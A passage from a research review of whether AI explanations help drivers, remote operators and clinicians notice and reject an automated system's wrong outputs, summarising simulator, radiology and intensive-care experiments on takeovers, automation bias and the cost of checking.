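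The researchers expected the benefit to appear in rare emergencies, and used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 of the German scenes. The model trained for consistency planned a suitable response in 31.8% of them, compared with 24.2% for the model trained only for accuracy and 15.4% for Alpamayo 1.5. On the strictest measure, which required the model to recognize the hazard in its text and respond because of it, the scores were 7.6%, 4.5% and 4.6%. The researchers call this a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but the difference is about five scenes versus three and could easily be chance. None of these tests put the model in control of a moving car, even in simulation, so they don't measure the errors that build up as a car follows its own plans.

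## Whether explanations help drivers rely on the car and take over in time

Even a faithful explanation can prevent a crash only if it reaches someone who can act on it. That may be a driver with a few seconds to take the wheel or a remote worker looking at video from a stopped car, but a passenger in the back seat can do very little.

### Who watches and who acts

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. The distinctions that matter for explanations are who has to watch the road and who has to act when the system can't handle a situation.

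| Level | What the system does | Who watches | Who acts when it can't cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver, with or without a warning |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives within set areas and conditions | System | System |
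| 5 | Drives anywhere | System | System |

A Level 3 car prompts the driver to take over by issuing a takeover request. A Level 2 car may fail silently, which means it misses a hazard and carries on without a prompt, so the driver has to notice without help.

Drivers have little time to take over. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, cite a review of 25 studies of urgent takeovers, in which drivers had 6.4 seconds on average and took about 3 seconds to react. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 80 meters in that time. Understanding the scene takes longer than reacting to it. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) reports that drivers detected 49% of hazards when they had 6 seconds to take over and 29% when they had 3 seconds.

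Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, used a simulator to study how drivers respond to a car's suggestions. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, their decisions came close to the best choice given how they valued safety and time, but with less time they tended to make the cautious choice whatever the car suggested. Explanations therefore have to come early enough to absorb, and last-moment ones have to be very short.

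### What drivers learn before they set off

An explanation given before the drive doesn't take up any of the time drivers have to take over. Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2020), in *Effect of instructing system limitations on the intervening behavior of drivers*, explained a system's limits to 96 people with no experience of driving automation. Some heard which function was missing, such as "System cannot recognize static objects on the road". Others heard about a scene they might meet, such as a highway lane closed because of objects on the road. The researchers also told half of each group explicitly that the system might fail to alert them.

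In the simulator, people whose instructions described scenes intervened safely 95% of the time and took 2.0 seconds to react, compared with 88% and 2.3 seconds for people whose instructions described functions. The first group could probably recognize a closed lane directly, whereas the second had to work out that traffic cones are static objects. People who got the explicit warning along with the functional description still tended to over-rely on the system, judging by their glances and interviews. Everyone received some instruction, so the experiment shows that wording matters but not how much instruction helps compared with none.

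Teaching drivers what they are responsible for may help more than teaching them what driver assistance can't do. DeGuzman (2023) compared the two kinds of training in a doctoral thesis. In a simulator, training about responsibility led drivers to take over sooner when a conflict was developing and to take fewer long glances at another task. Training about limits brought no such benefit, and interviews suggested that it may put some new drivers off using the technology.

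Knowing what the automation can't do also doesn't keep a driver alert. Rice University (2019) describes a simulator study in which 60 drivers had to watch for vehicles stopped at intersections and sticking out into their lane. The drivers knew that the automation couldn't detect this hazard, but they often missed it, and they did worse the longer they rode.

### Messages and displays on the road

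*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested spoken messages on 64 students in a simulator. The students drove themselves for about half an hour, but the car braked automatically for sudden hazards. Depending on the group, the car announced what it was doing ("Car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), both, or nothing.

Students who heard only what the car was doing strayed over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why. Among students who weren't told what the car was doing, hearing the reason made no difference. The other five measures of driving, including collisions, showed no significant effect. Six independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would produce at least one about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence. The significant result was also an interaction between the two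 kinds of message, which doesn't show that any message was better than none.

The students who heard both messages drove most safely but felt worst. Koo and colleagues suspect that the longer message was too much to process. The car always braked for good reason, so the experiment did not test whether explanations help drivers catch a car's mistakes.

Displays of the car's uncertainty have done better on takeovers. Drivers who saw this uncertainty as seven bars in the instrument cluster took control faster than drivers without the bars and could spend longer on other tasks. A later simulator experiment also found safer takeovers and better-calibrated trust, but the display increased drivers' workload and interfered with their other tasks. As with the scouting robot's confidence figures, the benefit depends on the machine being less confident when it is about to fail. For example, a car that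 hasn't detected a pedestrian may wrongly classify the road as empty and show no uncertainty.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure in *From Awareness to Intent*. They put 48 drivers in a moving simulator and projected information onto the view ahead. One group saw boxes around everything the car had detected, another saw the car's planned path as a green line, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Each driver faced six silent failures, such as the car missing a pedestrian who walked out from behind a parked vehicle. The displays accurately showed what the car had detected or planned, so a missed pedestrian had no box, or the green line ran straight through them. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds.

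Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures analyzed (85.3%), and the type of display made no significant difference to whether they did. Darkness and hidden hazards mattered far more. The experiment was close to an ideal case for the operator argument, since the driver could see the pedestrian and the display showed that the car couldn't. But with only 12 drivers per group, it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

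Wang and colleagues still see an indirect benefit. All three displays were associated with higher situation awareness, the driver's understanding of what is around the car and what will happen next, and drivers with higher awareness took over more often. But drivers rated their own awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had caught the hazard. Catching it may have raised their ratings, rather than higher awareness helping them catch it, and the researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such answers.

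The effect on trust was clearer. Compared with no display, showing the planned path raised trust by 15.5 points and showing the path with boxes raised it by 20.8, when the average rating was 45.7. Boxes alone did not raise trust significantly, even though drivers reported the highest awareness with them. Drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed to respond to a hazard. They may have valued a display that let them see the failure coming, but showing the path did not make the car more capable.

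### Explaining a takeover request

Wiehr and colleagues had 23 people play a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove toward a construction zone. A beep signaled them to take over 15 seconds before the zone. In one condition, the beep was followed by a spoken explanation, which described a red car driving erratically ahead, suggested that its driver might be ill or drunk, and repeated the instruction to take over. In English, the explanation is 35 words long and would take about 14 seconds to say at an ordinary pace, which is almost the whole handover. One participant reported understanding the beep, but "then I forgot because the explanation distracted me".

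In two other conditions, participants got a warning 15 seconds before the beep, with or without the explanation. They ranked all four conditions from 1 (best) to 4.

| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Early warning with explanation | 1.70 |
| Early warning only | 1.87 |
| Explanation after the beep | 2.83 |
| Beep only | 3.61 |

The early warning accounts for most of this preference, and adding an explanation to the warning made no significant difference. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the versions, and the researchers did not report how well people drove after taking over, so the rankings are evidence only about comfort.

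Drivers can also feel informed when they are not. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler et al., 2021) compared eight ways of presenting information during a takeover with a version that presented none, in an online experiment with 225 people. Participants rated the informative versions higher, but abstract information did not improve their situation awareness on an objective measure. When drivers have only seconds to respond, an instruction may be more useful than a reason. The review of drivers' attention reports that cues are more effective when they show the path around a hazard than when they point at the hazard.

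Explaining the reason for a takeover request may help drivers more with the next takeover than with the current one. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* that a busy scene can contain several possible causes for a request. A driver who can't tell which one applies may hesitate, and may learn the wrong lesson about what the car can handle. In a simulator experiment, drivers who heard voice messages giving the trigger and the reason understood the system's limits better. When the car then failed to issue a necessary request, the vast majority took over unprompted, which significantly reduced the probability of a collision.

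This result is the best evidence here that explanations prevent crashes. The explanations worked as training. Earlier takeover requests had taught drivers what to look for, so they did not have to interpret a reason while the hazard approached. The result is also consistent with the advantage of describing scenes before the drive.

Researchers have also tried explaining takeover requests afterward, when there is no hurry. In one simulator study, forty people each went through three takeovers, and half received explanations. The explanations made people feel they understood the system better but had no overall effect on trust or acceptance. Trust did fall among those who received an explanation after a takeover caused by roadwork. Someone who has just learned that the car can't handle roadwork has good reason to trust it less there. The study measured attitudes, so it can't show whether these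 drivers would have handled the next construction zone better.

### When the car drives well and explains badly

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people short simulated clips of a car dealing with situations such as a pedestrian in the road. Each person saw nine situations three times, with identical, correct driving but a different explanation each time. A correct explanation might be "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason, and the third also misdescribed the car's action as merging right. The table gives average ratings out of 10 and the share of answers in which people preferred relying on the car to taking control.

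| Explanation | Comfort | Preferred to rely on the car | Satisfaction with explanation | Confidence in the car's driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.59 | 36.5% | 6.38 | 5.16 |
| Wrong reason | 3.48 | 24.3% | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Wrong action and reason | 2.71 | 16.0% | 2.20 | 2.84 |

Every difference between the rows was significant. Confidence in the driving fell further when the stated action would have caused an accident if the car had taken it. Participants could not intervene, so the study measured only their stated preference for relying on the car. The study had no version without explanations, so the results show the harm done by wrong explanations but not any benefit from correct ones. Seeing the same clip three times may have made the errors unusually obvious.

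Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated the driving lower even though it hadn't changed. Whether people were wrong to do so depends on how the car produces its explanations. If the word "cyclist" comes from the same perception module that the planning module uses, the car may have mistaken the pedestrian for a cyclist and braked correctly by luck. If a separate language model writes the explanation, the error may have nothing to do with the driving.

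Suppose a car mishandles 1 situation in 100. If it gives a wrong explanation in half of those situations and in 5% of the others, a wrong explanation raises the chance that it is mishandling the situation from 1% to about 9%. If wrong explanations are equally common in both, the chance stays at 1%. Hand-labeled outputs of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 give a rough idea of how wrong explanations and unsafe driving are related in practice. Eight of the 50 trajectories with unreliable texts were unsafe (16%), compared with nine of the 100 with reliable texts (9%), a difference that could easily be chance.

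Some loss of confidence is reasonable when a passenger doesn't know where the explanation came from. But the clips allowed only two responses, relying on the car or taking over, when it is often more sensible to keep relying on the car and watch it more closely. A Level 2 driver should be watching anyway, so extra suspicion does little harm. But if a badly written explanation leads someone to take over from a car that drives better than they do, the trip becomes more dangerous.

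### Robotaxi passengers and remote staff

A robotaxi passenger can at most ask the car to pull over. An explanation might help them decide whether to do that, or whether to ride again, but they can't use it to correct the maneuver. Research on passengers therefore mostly measures how they feel. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, found that specific explanations that exposed errors in the car's perception made passengers more anxious. Vague explanations did not make them feel safer. Robotaxi operators thus have a commercial reason to show explanations only when perception is working well, which would make passengers comfortable without making the car safer.

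Remote assistance is different because a worker's answer to the car's request for help can change what the car does. The worker may also have more time than a driver, since the car can often wait where it is. Waymo has said that its remote staff can see live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional view of its surroundings. Staff can use these to judge the scene for themselves, but the views don't necessarily show what the car has concluded or why.

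In the Austin school-bus case, the remote agent gave the wrong answer. If the perception module had detected the flashing lights or the stop arms, a message reporting this might have prompted the agent to look again before answering. But when the module is wrong, the same kind of message might lead an agent to accept the error without checking, which is known as automation bias. Companies could find out which happens more often by replaying recorded requests to their staff, with and without the car's assessment.

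## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

Clinicians usually have more time than drivers and can recheck the X-ray or the patient's chart before acting on a recommendation, so if explanations help any operators catch errors, they should help clinicians. Experiments also show that wrong suggestions can strongly affect clinicians, even though they are trained to do the task unaided.

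### How far a wrong suggestion can mislead

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

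| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The software could display its results as a heatmap, which users could turn off, according to the figure captions in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Accuracy was low when the suggestions were wrong, even though this visual explanation was available. It's unclear whether the heatmap helped or hurt, because the experiment had no version without one. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so it's also unclear how well the radiologists would have done alone. Some of the gap may come from right suggestions raising their accuracy on the other cases.

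*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include that comparison, with nine readers judging 20 brain scans both with and without AI. When the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% of scans unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, but the pattern fits the mammography result, in which experience gave some protection.

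An AI system can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The radiologists also spent less time looking at those cancers. Karraz and Shahin had suggested that a missing alert could mislead clinicians in this way. Attaching an explanation to each alert would not help in these cases, because the AI gives no alert when it misses a cancer.

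General warnings about AI may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy.

These experiments include far more errors than a good tool would make. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and the AI cut the reading workload by 44%. Clinicians can therefore be badly misled on individual cases and still do better overall, if the AI is right often enough. The trial doesn't show how often radiologists rejected wrong advice.

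### Heatmaps from biased models

A University of Michigan team tested whether saliency maps help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause.

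Participants assessed two patients without AI and then six with it. A reasonably accurate model made the predictions for three of the six, and models that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the X-ray with each prediction.

| AI shown | Clinicians' accuracy | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
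| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is still possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

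The heatmaps contained useful evidence, but it was hard to interpret. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To use this evidence, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and conclude that its prediction was poor evidence about the lungs. Few people would make all those connections while diagnosing a patient.

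The heatmaps showed the kind of mismatch that the operator argument depends on, and the clinicians knew enough to recognize it, but their accuracy barely changed. This result is a problem for any policy that relies on clinicians to review the basis of a recommendation, as the FDA's exemption for some decision-support software does.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Written explanations might work better because they state the reason instead of pointing to a region of the image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses. One group worked alone, and the other three saw output from GPT-4, a language model far weaker than current ones.

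The first group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. The third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was itself correct, and the figures for the list refer to its first diagnosis.

| GPT-4 output | Gain over no AI | AI's diagnosis right | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
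|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 2.5 points | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, raising the number it got right from 15 to 16 of the 20 cases. One extra right answer could raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 points, if nobody in the group would otherwise have got that case right. The rest of the difference could be due to chance.

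Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the AI being correct by looking only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. The list of five diagnoses, which had the lowest overall accuracy of the AI formats, scored highest on these cases at 95.8%. The researchers note that this method also excludes cases where the AI's help made the most difference. When they kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the AI was correct, step-by-step reasoning still performed better (P = 0.016). The format may therefore have some benefit of its own, but its size is uncertain.

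There is less evidence that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30%) as with a single diagnosis (25–31%). How often they followed correct diagnoses differed more clearly. The reasoning seems closer to the persuasive explanation in the hundred-case example than to the discriminating one, except that radiologists did not clearly accept more errors.

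Radiologists also seem to have paid little attention to flaws in the reasoning. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time if it contained an error. Radiologists who checked each step would probably have been more doubtful when the explanation was flawed, though many may have recognized the right diagnosis without it.

When the first diagnosis in the list of five was wrong, radiologists still followed it in most cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so people stop looking for others. The comparison with other formats isn't quite fair, because GPT-4 made more errors in this format, and the additional cases it got wrong may also have been harder for radiologists.

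### Deference to language models

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that text such as "First, I identify the relevant variables" resembles human deliberation. Readers may then treat the model as something that can think, and so as a possible substitute for their own judgment. Whether they defer to it also depends on whether they believe it knows more than they do. Because the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, Lack and colleagues would discourage people from asking models to give users reasons.

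This is an argument about how deference could arise, and Lack and colleagues accept that displayed reasoning doesn't necessarily increase it. Spitzer and colleagues' results give the argument only limited support. Radiologists deferred to wrong answers most when they saw the list, which had no long chain of reasoning. The step-by-step text did not make them follow wrong diagnoses noticeably more than a single diagnosis did.

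Physicians can also defer too little. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, not significantly different from the 74% scored by those without it, even though they could have asked the model to explain its answers. The model alone scored 92%. If developers used explanations to close this gap, they would need to get people to accept more of the model's correct advice without also accepting more of its wrong advice.

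### Unsafe doses in intensive care

In a simulated intensive care ward, doctors rejected most of the dangerous advice they received from an AI system. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 doctors in a ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a patient chart and a researcher playing a nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the AI system's recommendation and could revise the choice. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

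Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if these were about to be carried out automatically. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if asking for a senior colleague's opinion also counts as catching the error. The nurse then argued for the AI in one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, and two junior doctors changed their minds and let the unsafe dose go ahead.

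Doctors probably did better here than the radiologists with mammograms because the wrong advice was easier to recognize. A doctor who has just chosen a moderate dose can see that the recommended one is many times higher without knowing why the system recommended it. A wrong BI-RADS category is harder to notice because it is usually close to a plausible one. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have made the doctors look better at stopping errors than they would be in practice.

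The doctors also stopped many safe recommendations. If a real system made unsafe recommendations in 20 of 1,000 cases and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 17 of the unsafe recommendations and about 284 of the 980 safe ones. Some of those 284 stops might be reasonable, since experts don't agree on the best doses for sepsis and the doctors' own choices varied widely. But stopping recommendations that often would remove much of the benefit of a system that was better than its users.

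The AI screen showed four explanations beside each recommendation:

- how much better the system rated its chosen dose than the alternatives
- how the dose would change the patient's predicted risk of death
- the five most important pieces of patient data
- the three past cases that had influenced the system most

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* on 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked. These doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference that could be due to chance with so few doctors. They also did not look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor when advice was unsafe. The study therefore gives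 no good evidence that doctors turned to the explanations when something looked wrong, though it was too small to show that they didn't.

Every doctor saw the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations affected decisions. The researchers also invented both the recommendations and the explanations, so the explanations could not have revealed a real fault in a model.

The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each type of explanation did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

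### Boxes and example images

The form of an explanation can change how quickly doctors accept advice without changing how well they judge it. In one experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. The explanations were either local, with a box drawn around the part of the X-ray that supposedly mattered, or comparisons with a typical image of the suggested disease.

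| Explanation | Correct when advice was right | Correct when advice was wrong | Time spent on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% | 19 seconds |
| Typical image | 85.3% | 26.1% | 23 seconds |

Boxes significantly improved accuracy when the advice was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. With three right suggestions for every wrong one, the boxes would raise overall accuracy from about 70% to 75%. But three-quarters of the wrong suggestions led to wrong diagnoses. Physicians also followed the advice faster when they saw a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers warn that this could increase overreliance, although their test included few wrong suggestions and might have missed a moderate effect.

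The type of explanation did not significantly affect how useful physicians said the advice was or how confident they felt in their diagnoses. They may not have noticed that the boxes were influencing them. Because everyone saw one type of explanation or the other, the experiment can't show whether either was better than no explanation.

### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews of these experiments reach different conclusions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found a gain, six found no effect and two found harm. Ud Din and colleagues, who reviewed only medical imaging, counted 23 of 34 studies as showing a positive effect on decisions, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative.

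Much of the difference may come from what the studies compared. Ud Din and colleagues included studies whose baseline was either AI without explanations or no AI at all. If a study compares doctors working alone with doctors who have both AI and explanations, the AI's advice could account for the whole improvement. In one study that they cite as positive, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy when working alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. AI with maps was clearly better than no AI, but the 0.8-point gain from adding the maps was not significant. Of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed after seeing the maps, 31% changed for the worse.

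The reviews also differ in the size of the studies they included. Jackson and colleagues required at least 30 participants per study. Of the 51 studies Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 of the 51 at high risk of bias. Small studies give less precise results, and if researchers are more likely to publish the encouraging ones, simply counting positive results will make explanations look better than they are.

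Even a study that compares AI advice with and without explanations may not show whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations improved accuracy, but the researchers used only cases where the advice was right, so anything that made participants agree more often would have raised their scores.

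In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight sleep specialists mark brief disturbances in overnight sleep recordings. When the specialists used AI to check work they had already done, their median performance at identifying individual events was about 30% better with a transparent version than with an opaque one. The transparent version marked the signals that had influenced the model, but it also showed the model's confidence and the threshold it used to flag an event. The benefit may have come from those numbers rather than the marked signals, as it did for people working with the scouting robot.

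The experiments in the table compared AI that came with explanations to a version with little or no explanation. Those with neurosurgeons, orthopedists and breast cancer clinicians come from Ud Din and colleagues' review.

| Participants | Explanation | Effect compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 457 hospital clinicians | Heatmaps | +1.5 points with a standard model, +2.3 with biased models (not significant) |
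| 101 radiologists | Step-by-step reasoning | +7.2 points, but the AI was also right more often |
| 35 neurosurgeons | Saliency maps | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| 16 orthopedists | Colored saliency maps | No improvement |
| 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer | Tumor location, with increasing detail | Accuracy fell |
| 8 sleep specialists | Marked signals, confidence and threshold | About 30% better as a later check |

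On this evidence, saliency maps do little or nothing to improve the accuracy of clinicians who already have the AI's prediction. Other kinds of explanation may do better, but both positive results have another plausible cause.

Very few studies have explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Ud Din and colleagues found six, of which two had positive results, two had negative results, one was mixed and one showed no effect. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases it had misclassified. In the mixed study, explanations made six clinicians more confident in wrong predictions as well as right ones. Jackson and colleagues identified three studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. They also cited two in which explanations of wrong advice had the desired effect of lowering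 trust in the AI.

The two positive studies used unusual designs that made readers weigh alternatives instead of looking at evidence for a single answer. In one, 16 readers saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten readers saw an argument for a diagnosis and an argument against it. The results are promising but need repeating because the studies had so few readers.

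Ud Din and colleagues also mention a larger experiment that they left out of their main count because people had made its explanations by hand. Its 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. Since the heatmaps were handmade, better software for producing them might not have changed the result.

Clinicians' opinions of explanations are much more favorable than these results. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 24 of 33 studies found that explanations increased trust or confidence, and 20 of 22 found that clinicians considered them useful in practice. But 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood AI outputs. Attitudes such as trust varied more in Jackson and colleagues' larger studies, where four found increases, three found decreases and three found no effect.

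Almost all of this research took place outside real clinical settings, including 43 of Jackson and colleagues' 45 studies. In one hospital emergency department, 45 physicians received AI predictions with heatmaps while treating patients and did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. Another study in Ud Din and colleagues' review reported better diagnosis at three centers.

None of the imaging studies followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to reject advice or lost the skill to do so. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes during that period could explain the drop. But if AI did cause it, clinicians would gradually lose the independent knowledge they need to recognize a wrong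 recommendation, however good its explanation.

### When no clinician checks the result

Some medical systems diagnose patients without a clinician reviewing each result. Sánchez describes a trial of software that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. No specialist read the images before the software gave its result. Among 900 people with diabetes, the software detected retinopathy in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not.

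Explanations can't help an operator reject wrong results here, because no operator is present when the software makes its decision. The case for the software's reliability is based on its measured error rates, as London recommends for medical AI in general. At these rates, screening 1,000 people, 200 of whom had the disease, would produce about 74 false alarms and 26 missed cases. An eye specialist would probably discover a false alarm at the patient's follow-up examination. People whose disease was missed would have no such appointment, so to find them the clinic would need to repeat the screening or have a specialist review a sample of negative results.

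## When an explanation makes an error easier to catch

Experiments on everyday tasks can help explain why results for robot operators, drivers and clinicians vary widely. These tasks need little training, so researchers can recruit hundreds of people and change one feature of the advice at a time. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people for three such tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from a law-school admission test.

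The study used cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. In most earlier studies, the AI was much more accurate than people. For example, in one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people could raise their scores just by agreeing with it more often.

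In a study by Bansal and colleagues, everyone who got an AI's advice saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation (highlighted words for reviews, a short argument for logic questions). On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. The AI was right 84% of the time, so people with the AI's help did better than either alone, but adding explanations made no significant difference on any task. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations written by a person did not significantly help with the reviews either.

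Book reviews were an exception, since explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got these reviews right, so the AI's mistakes were probably easy to spot.

Other experiments had similar results. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues had 300 people predict either incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. The AI's predictions helped with incomes, but adding a short rule to explain each prediction did not significantly improve performance further on either task. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) used a game and a simulated radiology exercise in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*. Explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, yet people finished faster and were often more accurate. This could be because explanations mainly helped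 people accept good advice quickly.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance is often a choice. People weigh, perhaps without noticing, the effort of checking an answer against what they might gain by checking. In many experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task without the AI. For example, checking an AI's list of the ingredients in a photographed meal and their calories takes much the same work as estimating the meal's calories oneself.

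In a simple version of this account, a person checks when:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance of an error, d is the chance that checking would find the error, L is the loss if the error is not caught, and c is the cost of checking. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | p | d | L | Value of checking | c | Does the person check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.05 | 0.4 | 100 | 2 | 3 | No |
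| Explanation that points to evidence | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Same explanation, but it also reassures | 0.01 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8 | 1 | No |

If the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, people in the second row catch 40 of the errors and those in the other two rows catch none. People in the third row are making a mistake by not checking, because the true chance of an error is still 5% and checking would be worth 4.

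The formula also suggests that people will check less as systems improve. Checking is worthwhile when the believed chance of error is above c / (d × L), which is 7.5% without an explanation and 1.25% with one that points to evidence. If an operator correctly believes that a system errs once in 1,000 cases, even the better explanation makes checking worthwhile only when the loss is more than 1,250 times c. A death or a serious crash is probably worse than that, but the operator would have to check every case and may never see the loss.

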